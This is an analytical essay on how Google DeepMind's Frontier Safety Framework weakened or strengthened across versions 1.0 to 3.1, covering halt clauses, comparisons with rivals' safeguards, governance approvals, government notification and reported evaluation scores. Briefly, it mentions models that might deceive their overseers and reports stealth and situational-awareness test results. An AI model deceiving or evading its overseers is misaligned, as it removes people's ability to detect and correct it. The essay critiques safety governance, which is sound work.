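Within days of the framework's publication in May 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) objected in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* that Google had promised nothing in it. He pointed out that Google DeepMind often used the word "aim" but never "commit". He wanted companies to make hard commitments and also describe their plans, while clearly distinguishing the two. He thought Google could have committed to regular testing, but that version 1.0 was too imprecise to support many other commitments because it didn't connect test results to particular safeguards.

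He was right about the wording, and Google hasn't used "commit" in any later version either. Rohin Shah, who helped develop the framework at Google DeepMind, replied in the comments that the company preferred to try it for a while and fix any problems, since the science was still early. He added that Google was already testing its models for dangerous capabilities without a formal commitment, and that he was glad its leadership thought carefully about which commitments to make.

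This is a reasonable defence of soft wording, but only for a trial period. A company that means to keep its promises will make fewer of them than one that doesn't, but if Google held back in 2024 because it had too little experience, its wording should have become firmer as it gained more.

Shah also clarified that "deployment" meant external deployment unless Google stated otherwise, and that the three-month testing interval covered models already in service. The framework made neither point clear, and a website comment doesn't bind the company. The glossary in version 3.1 defines external and internal deployment, which is a small improvement.

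One wording is weaker than another if it allows something the other ruled out, so a revision can't weaken a sentence that ruled out nothing. Several sentences in version 1.0 ruled out almost nothing. For example, Google could miss its "aim" of testing at every sixfold rise in effective compute without breaking its word, although people could still have asked why. The passage on what happens when safeguards aren't ready did rule something out, so a revision could weaken it.

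### The halt clause

This passage deals with a model that becomes dangerous faster than Google can protect it.

| Version | What Google wrote about a hold | What the version rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | "we would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols" | Letting a model reach a CCL without appropriate security, or deploying it there without appropriate safeguards |
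| 2.0 | "the response plan may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" | Nothing through this sentence. A separate rule prevents general availability without an approved safety case |
| 3.0 | No such sentence | External release, and large-scale internal use at the research CCLs, without an approved safety case |
| 3.1 | No such sentence | External release, and high-risk internal use at the research thresholds, unless the governance function accepts the residual risk |

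The "or" in version 1.0 is a smaller loophole than it looks. It let Google run more precise tests instead of pausing, but Google DeepMind stated that both options were meant to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security, and that no model at a CCL was deployed without appropriate safeguards. More precise tests can achieve this only by showing that the model is still below the CCL. If Heron, the imaginary model, had already reached it, Google would have had to pause or find another protocol that served the same purpose.

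The clause also used "would", which is a little softer than "will". More importantly, Google could have avoided a pause by deciding that its existing safeguards were "appropriate".

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind changed "would" to "may involve", so a response plan complies with this sentence whether or not it includes a pause. The trigger also changed, from appropriate safeguards not being ready in version 1.0 to somebody's judgment that the readily available ones might not be sufficient. This is one of the clearest cases of weakening in the revisions, and it came nine months into the trial period that Shah had described.

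Version 3.0 left out the halt clause. This weakened the framework very little, because the clause no longer required anything. The main loss was that an employee who wanted a pause could no longer point to a passage naming it as an option.

The later versions are stronger on releases than the original clause. Under version 1.0, Google intended to hold back a model if its safeguards weren't ready, but nobody in particular had to confirm that they were. When a company relies on a halt clause, somebody has to argue for stopping. Since version 3.0, a model that has reached a misuse CCL stays inside the company until the governance function approves its release, so the people who want to launch it have to argue for release.

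Approval before release is less useful when the danger appears afterwards. Suppose Heron is below every CCL when Google releases it, but six months later outsiders build software around it that brings out a critical capability. A hold on "further deployment" could have covered this. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 allow Google to update its safeguards in response to what it learns, but they don't mention withdrawing the model, whereas the Anthropic policy quoted by METR did.

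### A pause in development

The bigger loss concerns models that Google is still training. Suppose Heron passes the alert threshold for full automation of AI research two months before its training ends, and Google's security team needs five more months to reach the level it considers appropriate.

Under version 1.0, Google would have had to pause unless it was confident that Heron would stay below the CCL, because security had to be in place before a model reached the CCL. Under version 2.0, the response plan might include a pause.

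Under versions 3.0 and 3.1, the security condition applies only once Heron has reached the CCL. Further development is then acceptable if security has reached the recommended level or Google judges it adequate for some other reason. Google doesn't state that training stops if neither is true, though a reader would assume that it does. Helen King's assurance to Axios doesn't settle whether training would stop, because it covered only launches.

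METR nevertheless credits version 3.0 with conditions for halting development as well as deployment. It supports both with a single passage, in which Google describes when it will consider a model's risk acceptable. This reading is generous, because a list of conditions for continuing only implies that the company will sometimes stop. Other companies say so outright. Microsoft, in the policy METR quotes, says that if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, "we will pause development and deployment". G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, says that it must pause further development of a model's capabilities if it can't reach the necessary level of security.

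These companies also decide for themselves when a risk is too high, so their promises aren't much harder to avoid than Google's, but they are easier to check. If Microsoft continued training after its staff had concluded that a risk was unmanageable, an investigator with the internal records could show that the company had broken its policy. At Google, the investigator would also have to rule out every other reason the company might have had for judging its security adequate.

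### What Google signed in Seoul

Four days after version 1.0 appeared, Google did use the word "commit", which Stein-Perlman had looked for, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories undertook to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to have processes for developing and deploying models only if they assessed that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds. In the extreme, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards can't keep the risk that low. The UK government featured this promise prominently in its press release.

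Version 1.0 matches the Seoul promise fairly well because its halt clause covers both development and deployment. Version 2.0 matches it poorly on development, because its "may involve" is much weaker than the promise's "commit not to". When it announced version 2.0, Google DeepMind called the Seoul commitments an important step towards common standards.

Versions 3.0 and 3.1 match the deployment half better than version 2.0 did, but cover only part of the development half. Inadequate security can make further development unacceptable, but inadequate deployment safeguards can't, because Google requires those only for external release and certain internal uses, "not further development". This makes sense if a model's only danger is misuse by outsiders, but less sense if the model might deceive its overseers, since, as METR points out, developers may be able to detect and correct some of these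 risks only during training. If Heron were well protected from theft but too dangerous to train further, no condition in version 3.1 would clearly require Google to stop.

The Seoul text is also loose. Each company chooses its own thresholds and assesses its own models. It may base the thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or "other relevant risk factors", a phrase that does not exclude comparison with rivals. Under the text, it should still be possible to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds, but this is harder now that most of Google's misuse thresholds depend on estimates of expected harm.

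Google's Seoul promise still stands, which partly makes up for the missing sentence. But the Seoul commitments are voluntary, while California's law requires Google to follow its framework, so a promise to pause would have more legal weight there. The law doesn't require Google to include such a promise. According to METR's excerpts, a framework has to describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.

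European rules may explain why Google replaced a promise with a set of criteria. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR also quotes, asks signatories to go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Version 3.0 similarly refers to "systemic risk" and lists the conditions under which Google will consider a risk acceptable, but the list doesn't include the code's word "only".

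The companies that made the Seoul commitments also promised to give public reasons for changes in their approach. Google gave no reason in version 3.0 for leaving out the halt sentence.

### From recommendations to acceptance criteria

Version 2.0 also contained an escape clause covering everything else in it. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". If a large rival had ignored the risk of biological weapons, Google DeepMind could have stopped testing for it without violating version 2.0.

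Version 3.0 removed this clause but added narrower conditions that refer to other developers. The table compares the main passages and omits version 1.0, which had no conditions of this kind.

| Subject | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's adoption of the framework | "May depend" on what others adopt | No such statement | No such statement |
| Mitigations that work only if everyone applies them | "Recommendations for the industry collectively" | "Most effective when adopted by industry as a whole" | Same as 3.0 |
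| Google may change a recommended security level if, for example | The model is little different from widely available ones that haven't demonstrably contributed to severe risks | The model is little different from publicly available ones with weaker security | Same as 3.0 |
| Security is adequate if | No stated test | It reaches the recommended level or Google otherwise judges it adequate, e.g. because it matches that of similar models | Same, with "based on mitigations already in place" as a further example |
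| Rivals' weaker safeguards | Not mentioned in the deployment procedure | A reason to think that a release adds little risk | Same as 3.0 |
| Introduction to the acceptance criteria | No list of criteria | "If, for example" | "If" |

Removing "may depend" was one of the most valuable changes in version 3.0. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) traced this history in a GovAI policy brief, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, and noted that some references to competitors remained. At least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models in this way, explicitly or implicitly.

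Google removed the word "recommendations" from the passage on industry-wide mitigations, but elsewhere in the framework it still "recommends" a security level for each CCL and still believes that these recommendations will be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applies them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI team member, says in its opening lines that Google "commits to" a higher security standard for misuse. This slightly overstates the commitment, because reaching the recommended level is only one way to meet the security condition, and Google can choose another.

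As the third row shows, version 2.0 let Google lower a recommended security level if similar models were already widely available and hadn't demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks. Meeting that condition would be weak evidence that the ability was less dangerous than Google had feared. Version 3.0 instead lets Google lower the level if similar models have weaker security. That means a thief could get something similar elsewhere, but it isn't evidence of how dangerous the ability is. The condition would still hold if criminals had already used one of those models in an attack.

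Google can also judge its security adequate because it matches or exceeds what other companies apply to comparable models, which is a weak test if those companies are careless. Version 3.1 adds the phrase "based on mitigations already in place". This may just mean that Google should compare its existing defences with those of other companies. But it could also be a separate reason to judge security adequate, in which case Google could meet the condition by deciding that its existing defences are enough.

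Google can also meet the security condition by judging that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. Some such exception is unavoidable, because anyone can copy published weights. In version 2.0, Google could use this judgment to lower a recommended security level, and version 3.0 added it to the acceptance criteria as well.

Elsewhere in the framework, Google has to find that the risk is acceptable. For open release, it has to find only that the benefits outweigh the risk, however large that risk is. A model that greatly helped medical research could pass this test even if it made a catastrophic attack noticeably more likely. The only remaining protection would be a strict reviewer, who could still block the release under the separate condition on deployment safeguards.

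The change from "if, for example" to "if" in version 3.1 is a clear gain. Version 3.0 gave examples of when Google DeepMind would consider the risk acceptable, so the company could have accepted a model for a reason that wasn't listed. Version 3.1 presents the same conditions as the actual criteria. "If" doesn't strictly mean "only if", but most people, and perhaps a court, would read a list of criteria that way. The gain is smaller for security than for deployment because the security condition still contains "otherwise assess" and "e.g.", which let Google add other reasons.

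Both versions also call for safeguards in proportion to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". The cost of a safeguard can therefore affect whether Google considers the remaining risk acceptable. Most companies would consider cost anyway, and it's better that Google admits it, but staff who object to an expensive safeguard can quote the phrase in support.

### The case for looking at rivals

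Google calls the safety of frontier models a "global public good", meaning that everyone benefits from it, including those who don't pay for it. Each company pays for its own safeguards, but how much they protect the public depends on what every other company does. If a terrorist can get the same help from a less careful company's model, another company's excellent filters may only lead him to use that model instead.

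Before criticising the resulting argument, Williams and colleagues describe it fairly. A company might reasonably ask why it should spend time and money on safeguards that don't make the world noticeably safer. The Frontier Model Forum notes that standards fixed at one point in time are consistent and clear, but could handicap development if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. If the most careful company loses its customers as a result, less careful ones will have more influence over how the technology develops.

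A conditional promise can be better than an unconditional one. Countries often agree to limit their weapons only if their rivals do the same, and few people would call that bad faith. If Google promises to keep strict safeguards as long as other developers do, those developers have a reason to keep theirs.

The argument depends on facts that a company will find hard to establish. According to Williams and colleagues, it would have to show that the other model has reached the same threshold, that its safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk. Companies struggle to measure the capabilities and safeguards of their own models, let alone someone else's, and they keep many security measures secret. The frameworks that Williams and colleagues examined don't explain how companies would establish these facts. A company under commercial pressure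 could easily overestimate a rival's model and underestimate its safeguards, since both mistakes would justify launching with weaker safeguards.

Some risks also grow with every extra user or model. A second chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms more people, even if the first is just as bad. An attacker may get more use from two models with different strengths than from either alone.

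Other industries don't usually excuse a risk by pointing to a careless competitor either. Williams and colleagues say it's hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a rival has had more deaths. They also describe a European transport principle that requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. That principle also involves a comparison with others, but it sets a minimum based on good practice, while Google's conditions allow a comparison with whichever similar model has the weakest safeguards.

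### Three developers

Suppose three companies, Ash, Birch and Cedar, have equally capable models. Every year 100 people look for help with an attack, and each of them tries all three models. Strict safeguards stop 99 of the 100, and loose ones stop 90. Suppose also that safeguards of the same kind fail for the same people, and that anyone who can beat strict safeguards can beat loose ones. The number of people who get help then depends only on the weakest safeguards among the three companies.

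| Situation | Ash | Birch | Cedar | People who get help each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All are strict | Strict | Strict | Strict | 1 |
| Cedar cuts costs | Strict | Strict | Loose | 10 |
| Ash and Birch follow | Loose | Loose | Loose | 10 |
| Cedar becomes strict again | Loose | Loose | Strict | 10 |
| Cedar becomes strict again, but the others never followed | Strict | Strict | Strict | 1 |

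The marginal-risk argument seems to work perfectly in the third row. Ash and Birch save money, and everyone who gets help would have got it from Cedar anyway. But if Cedar later becomes strict, its change prevents nobody from getting help, whereas it would have prevented nine people a year if Ash and Birch had stayed strict.

After that, each company can truthfully say that better safeguards on its own model would achieve nothing. Suppose a company would pay for strict safeguards only if they stopped at least two people from getting help. If the other two companies are strict, its own strict safeguards stop nine people and are worth the money. If either of the others is loose, they stop nobody. So whether all three are strict or all three are loose, no company has a reason to change alone. A conditional promise helps the companies stay strict, but it doesn't move them from loose to strict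 unless they also agree to tighten their safeguards together. Google's framework contains no commitment to do this.

The example is also generous to Ash, because it assumes that the same people beat every company's loose safeguards. If each model's safeguards fail independently, the number of people who get help after Cedar cuts costs is

100 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90) ≈ 12

When Ash follows, it becomes

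100 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 20

Ash's decision now helps eight more people a year, even though Ash is no worse than Cedar. The truth is probably in between, since a jailbreak that works on one model often, but not always, works on others. Google considers it "likely" that the marginal risk is low when similar models have few safeguards. To know whether that is true for Heron, Google would need to find out how much the models' weaknesses overlap.

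So far the companies have only matched one another. They can also drift downwards without anyone taking a large step. In version 3.1, the governance function has to judge whether the increase in the likelihood of harm from a proposed release is acceptable, and a small increase might be. Go back to the assumption that the weakest company determines the total, and suppose each company is willing to let one more person a year get help than the world already allows. Ash loosens its safeguards until the total is 2. Birch takes 2 as its baseline and goes to 3, and Cedar goes to 4. After *r* rounds the total is

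1 + 3*r*

Three rounds bring it to 10, the same as if Cedar had cut all its costs at once. Each of the nine decisions let only one more person get help. A fixed limit of 2 would have stopped Birch at the second decision.

Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect. The abstract of *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* raises a similar concern about developers who switch from comparing their models with a world without modern AI to comparing them with the riskiest models already available. Google makes both comparisons. Its baseline for the misuse CCLs prevents this drift, but its later comparison with current models allows it.

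The essay *Marginal risk is BS* adds that a company can make any increase look small by taking smaller steps. It also argues that, with only three to ten frontier developers, each one's share of the total risk can't be that small. A commenter replied with a counterexample. Suppose each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, the first to succeed decides the outcome, and there is a 90% chance that its AI is badly aligned. The chance of catastrophe is

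(1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 89.28%

The figure is 86.4% with two developers, so the third adds 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total. The essay's author accepted the correction.

The commenter's arithmetic is right, but it also shows the problem with judging each developer by its marginal risk. Each of the three can say that it adds only 2.88 points. These contributions total 8.64 points, which leaves more than 80 points of risk for which nobody is responsible. A regulator who approved each developer because its own contribution was small would have approved an 89% chance of catastrophe.

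Companies need not ignore their rivals, and a few extra conditions would remove much of the danger. In its policy, for example, OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the other developer and to share information to support that claim, according to the excerpts in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). If Ash, Birch and Cedar all followed such a rule, they could still loosen their safeguards after one of them did, but none could use the comparison to become the least protective of the three. Google's framework allows the comparison but includes neither promise.

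Google could also limit the comparison to models whose weights are already public. If Cedar had published its weights, it could never have become strict again, so Ash and Birch would have lost much less by following. Williams and colleagues say the European code apparently permits this kind of comparison for security, but that it is less clear whether companies may use it for other safeguards. Google's wording is broader because it covers any "publicly available" model, including a chatbot whose safeguards a rival might fix the following week.

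## Who decides, who is told and how often the text is reviewed

Nearly every rule in the framework depends on someone judging whether a risk is acceptable or a safeguard is adequate. In version 2.0, Google named some of the people who would make these judgments, but it removed the names in version 3.0.

| Decision | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the response plan after an alert | Nobody named | Bodies "such as" three named councils | No approval mentioned | Same as 3.0 |
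| Approving a release at a CCL | Nobody named | "The appropriate corporate governance body" | "The appropriate governance function" | Same as 3.0 |
| Checking that Google follows the framework | Nobody named | AGI Safety Council, periodically | Yearly assessment, assessor not named | Same as 3.0 |

### The councils

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind wrote only that "we" would formulate a response plan and, if necessary, put a model on hold. "We" could have meant the researchers who ran the tests, a committee or the chief executive.

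The three councils in version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework were the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) At least two of them already existed. In slides from September 2024, the company's head of product policy and partnerships described the Responsibility and Safety Council as evaluating projects against Google's AI Principles and advising the teams behind them (Belias, 2024). Shane Legg, a company co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council.

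Version 2.0 gave these councils more power, because a team can ignore advice but can't proceed without a required approval. It isn't clear how much their role changed in practice, since two months later Google DeepMind (2025) still described the AGI Safety Council as "making recommendations on safety measures". The words "such as" and "and/or" also let Google bypass any one council. If the AGI Safety Council had rejected the response plan for Heron, the imaginary model, Google could have taken the plan to the Trust & Compliance Council without breaking its rules.

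Version 3.0 removed the names and the requirement that a governance body approve response plans. Removing the approval requirement is probably more serious, because the response plan determines whether Heron gets more safeguards or only more tests. Under version 2.0, a governance body had to agree to that choice. Since version 3.0, the framework has not required the team that writes the plan to get anyone else's approval before carrying it out.

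Version 3.0 extended the approval requirement for releases but made the approver harder to identify, because a "governance function" could be a council, a department or one executive.

At least one of the councils still existed in December 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) said that its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews safety assessments and implements mitigations. A council that does both may end up reviewing safeguards it helped put in place.

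The governance section that Google DeepMind added in version 3.1 is three sentences long. Google calls its governance structure "well-established and comprehensive" and says it has clearly defined who is responsible for what, but doesn't give the definitions. It also mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI team member, objects that Google doesn't explain how escalation works or what happens when internal teams disagree. Governance matters most in such cases. If the safety staff think Heron is too dangerous to release and the product staff don't, a reader can't tell who decides, or even whether that person works at Google DeepMind or its parent company.

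Company reorganisations are a reason to name councils in the framework, even though they can make the names outdated and a name reveals little about a council's members or powers. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in August that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind to the part of the company that handles lobbying and public policy. Some people inside Google worried that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models.

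Outsiders can't tell from version 3.1 whether this team has any part in the framework's decisions. If it does, the people who judge Heron's risks may now report to executives whose job is to influence AI regulation, and Google could make that change without editing the framework. A description of a named role and what its holder can block would have stayed accurate through most reorganisations and told readers more than the councils' names did.

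### When Google would tell a government

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind was "exploring internal policies" on alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies" when, for example, a model met the evaluation thresholds. In some cases it might also have shared its safeguard plans and their results. This committed Google to nothing, but the suggested trigger was early. A government told about Heron at the alert threshold might have had months to prepare.

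Version 2.0 turned the idea into an aim and moved the trigger much later. Before Google aims to tell a government anything about Heron, it has to conclude that:

1. Heron has reached a CCL.
2. This poses a risk that is unmitigated.
3. The risk is material.
4. The risk is to "overall public safety".
5. Sharing the information would help to make AI safe.

Even then, Google says only that it "aims" to share information with "appropriate" authorities. The information "may include" facts about the model, test results and plans for safeguards, subject to confidentiality, security and Google's interest in protecting proprietary material.

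Most of these conditions are reasonable individually. No government wants a notice about every new chatbot, and a detailed account of what Heron knows about pathogens would be dangerous if it leaked. But all five have to hold, and Google judges each of them. Suppose that Heron really does meet all five, and that Google's staff have an 80% chance of recognising each one. If the judgments are independent, the chance that they recognise all five is

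0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

The real figure would probably be higher, since the same people would make all the judgments and a careful team would tend to get them all right. It still couldn't exceed 80%.

The word "unmitigated" narrows the clause most. If Heron's safeguards are good enough, Google can consider the risk mitigated and has nothing to disclose. If they aren't, Google should keep Heron inside the company, and might then decide that an unreleased model poses no material risk to the public. The clause therefore applies mainly after something has gone wrong, such as the theft of a model's weights or the discovery after release that a model has reached a CCL. A government would then learn of the danger when it had the least time to act and disclosure would embarrass Google most.

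Google DeepMind kept all five conditions in version 3.0, with trivial changes of wording, and left the clause unedited in version 3.1. But the clause covers only CCLs, and version 3.1 turned the stealth threshold into a TCL, so the clause no longer covers models that reach that threshold unless they also reach a CCL. Google probably did not intend this, and adding "or TCL" would fix it.

### Outside evaluators

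Google has mentioned outside evaluators in every version without promising to use them. In version 1.0 it said it would "explore" how to involve independent third parties in assessing and mitigating risks. In version 2.0 it said it "may use additional external evaluators" if it needed their expertise to judge how close a model was to a CCL. Since version 3.0 its analysis has included reviewing "external evaluations" where appropriate. This wording is firmer, but Google could satisfy it by reading tests that somebody else had chosen to run. According to the review of version 3.1, Google doesn't specify what role outside experts would have or what information they would receive.

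Google could have chosen a better trigger by promising an outside test whenever a model passed an alert threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, which Google DeepMind helped to found, considers third-party assessments particularly valuable when a model is approaching or has reached a capability threshold, and Google already has an alert threshold for that moment. The Forum also notes that few organisations yet do this work. That is a fair reason for caution about promising a test of every model, but a weaker one for the few that set off an alert.

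Google's practice has varied under this loose wording. It had given earlier Gemini models to the UK's AI safety institute for evaluation, but in April 2025 it didn't answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model's first safety report didn't mention external testing, according to a timeline in *Open Letter Background Information* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. Google added a reference to "third party external testers" 12 days later, without naming them.

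Google DeepMind has since become more open about external testing. In December 2025 it named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts it worked with on testing models, including Gemini 3. Its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon has a general section on independent external safety testing and further ones for CBRN, cyber and manipulation. None of the framework's four versions required these disclosures, so the silence about Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't breach version 2.0, then in force.

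### From yearly updates to yearly reviews

In versions 1.0 and 2.0, Google promised "periodic" reviews of the framework but set no deadline. In version 3.0, it promised to update the framework at least once a year, or sooner if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or Google's adherence to it, had been "materially undermined". In version 3.1, Google changed "updated" to "reviewed".

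If 13 months passed without a new version, outsiders could tell under version 3.0 that Google had missed its deadline. Under version 3.1, they couldn't tell from the website whether Google's staff had reviewed the framework and left it unchanged or had forgotten to review it.

Requiring the framework to be "reviewed" rather than updated is arguably more sensible. A company shouldn't have to rewrite a framework that works, and a compulsory rewrite also gives it a chance each year to loosen the rules. The older promise was also weaker than it sounded, because it said only that Google "may" change its thresholds or methods after the assessment, so a very small edit might have counted as an update. But Google could have dropped the compulsory rewrite and still published the date and result of each review.

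Version 3.0 also introduced a yearly assessment of whether Google has followed the framework, and version 3.1 keeps it. Under version 2.0, the AGI Safety Council was to review implementation, but it had no deadline. The newer versions don't name who does the assessment, so the people who applied the framework could also be the ones who assess whether they applied it properly. Unnamed governance bodies look at the result, and Google doesn't have to publish it.

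It is also unclear what Google would have to do after a bad result. The steps it lists are updating its risk domains and thresholds, and its approaches to testing and mitigation. If the assessment found that Google had released Heron without the required approval, this passage would not oblige the company to withdraw Heron or tell anyone. Google could even respond by relaxing the rule it had broken. Still, the assessment is an improvement, because staff who have to report on compliance every year will find it harder to overlook a breach, and their findings would help an investigator.

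### What an outsider could verify

The table separates what a member of the public could check from what an investigator with access to Google's records could check.

| Commitment | Member of the public | Investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Governance bodies approve response plans (2.0) | No | Yes, by looking for the approval |
| The governance function approves releases at a CCL (3.0 and 3.1) | No | Partly, since Google decides who counts as the function |
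| Google aims to tell governments about an unmitigated risk (2.0 onwards) | No | Only if the records show that staff thought all five conditions held |
| Google reviews external evaluations "as appropriate" (3.0 and 3.1) | Can see any testing that Google or the testers disclose, but not whether it was enough | Much the same, because the wording sets no minimum |
| Google updates the framework every year (3.0) | Yes | Yes |
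| Google reviews the framework every year (3.1) | Only if Google announces the review or publishes a new version | Yes |
| Google assesses its own adherence every year (3.0 and 3.1) | No | Yes |

The commitment to a yearly update is the only one in the table that the public could have checked without Google's help. Google met it by publishing version 3.1 five months before the deadline, but that version removed the commitment.

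## The early-2025 pledge and the timing of revisions

In the announcement of version 1.0, Dragan and colleagues wrote that Google aimed to have the framework "fully implemented by early 2025". In the document itself, Google DeepMind left out "fully" and predicted that early 2025 would be well before the risks materialised.

Neither text defines implementation, but the procedure in version 1.0 could not have worked without:

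- an early warning evaluation, with a pass condition, for each of the seven CCLs
- a round of tests at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning
- a response plan for any model that passed
- safeguards ready for use, or a way to hold the model back until they were

A company that had only built and run the tests could reasonably say it had implemented the framework, but not that it had fully implemented it.

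### What Google had in place

On 4 February 2025 Google DeepMind announced that it had "implemented" the framework in how it evaluates and governs frontier models such as Gemini 2.0. That claim covers the tests and perhaps some of the decisions that follow them. Google gave no scores for Gemini 2.0, and it didn't claim to have kept to the testing intervals or to have safeguards ready. It published version 2.0 of the framework the same day, replacing version 1.0 at about the time the whole procedure should have been working.

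Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), a short account of how it built and tested the model, on 16 April, about three weeks after releasing the model. It said then that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". By 9 May, Google had added the results to the card and compared them with those of Gemini 2.0 Pro. It said its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL. This is how the safety buffer was supposed to work, and it is fairly good evidence that Google had tested Gemini 2.0 as it said.

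The updated card also shows that some of the work was unfinished. Google had no "dedicated evaluations" for the CCL on accelerating AI research, although a version of that threshold had existed since May 2024. Instead it used RE-Bench, a set of machine learning tasks that take a skilled person several hours each. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse than experts, so Google concluded that it probably couldn't speed up research much. This reasoning is sound when a model scores poorly, but Google can't rely on it once models start to do well.

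The first public evidence that the safeguards part of the framework worked came in August 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning at once. Google may have been ready to apply those safeguards earlier, but it had not reported a model that needed them. Google hasn't published the dates of its test rounds, so outsiders can't tell whether it ever kept to the testing intervals in version 1.0. On this evidence, Google met the weaker pledge in the framework document and probably missed the stronger one in the announcement, at least for one critical capability level (CCL).

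### The list of future work

Version 1.0 ended with a list of improvements that Google aimed to make in later versions.

| Planned in May 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Model the risks more precisely and refine the CCLs | Delivered, though several of the refined CCLs are harder to measure |
| Forecast when models will reach the CCLs | Mostly undelivered. Google warned in 2025 that a model might reach the cyber CCL within months, but has published no wider forecast |
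| Give testers state-of-the-art elicitation | Partly delivered. Testers got more tools and attempts, while the framework only "seeks" an appropriate effort |
| Match each CCL to a security level | Delivered in version 2.0, using RAND's levels |
| Match each CCL to a deployment level | Dropped in version 2.0 in favour of a safety case |
| Cover misaligned AI | Delivered in version 2.0, made illustrative in 3.0 and partly restored in 3.1 |
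| Cover chemical, radiological and nuclear risks | Delivered in version 2.0 |
| Add higher CCLs, especially when models come close to the existing ones | Not delivered for biology or cyber, where models did come close |
| Explore alerting outside bodies when, for example, a model meets the evaluation thresholds | Changed to an aim of telling governments, usually much later |
| Explore involving independent third parties | Delivered in practice, but never promised in the framework |

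Google did a good part of what it had planned, including some of the most useful items. It took longer to carry out the chemical part than to write it down. When it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think, Google still had no open-ended questions of its own on chemical weapons and relied on outside testers there. By November 2025, its own experts were testing Gemini 3 Pro in all four CBRN fields.

The item on higher CCLs is the most revealing. In 2024 Google thought it might add a more advanced threshold when models approached an existing one, which would have stayed unchanged. When models came close in 2025, Google redefined the existing thresholds instead.

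### Revisions and test results

The timeline below uses the dates of the framework's four versions and the dates in *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's online list of its model cards.

| Date | Event | Version applied | Result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Version 1.0 | | |
| 4 February 2025 | Version 2.0 | | Google says it has used the framework to evaluate Gemini 2.0 |
| Late March 2025 | Release of Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | None at release |
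| By 9 May 2025 | Results for Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | Cyber alert threshold reached |
| 1 August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 2.0 | CBRN alert threshold reached and CCL not ruled out; cyber alert threshold still reached |
| 22 September 2025 | Version 3.0 | | |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 | Cyber alert threshold still reached; CBRN alert threshold not reached |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.0 | Cyber alert threshold reached |
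| 17 April 2026 | Version 3.1 | | |
| 13 August 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.1 | No TCL or CCL reached |
| 13 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 3.1 | No significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research |

Fortune reported that critics considered the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report a breach of Google's public commitments. When Google published the results, they included the first alert it had reported under the framework. The company thought revisions of the model "in the next few months" might reach the CCL for assisting with cyberattacks. It was accelerating its work on safeguards and planned to test more often. It had already repeated some of the cyber tests on an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did about as well as the March version.

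The next table gives the main scores. In the cyber tests, a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden piece of information. The key-skills tests cover particular steps of an attack, and the hard ones are at the level of an experienced professional.

| Test | 2.5 Pro (March version) | 2.5 Deep Think | 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber key skills, hard | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
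| Complete simulated attacks | Not used | Not used | 0 of 13 |
| Older cyber tests: easy, medium, hard | 75 of 76, 10 of 13, 1 of 13 | 73 of 76, 13 of 13, 3 of 13 | Retired |
| RE-Bench (1 = a good human-written solution) | 0.73 | 0.96 | Substantially below the alert threshold |
| Situational awareness | 2 of 11 | 3 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Stealth | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

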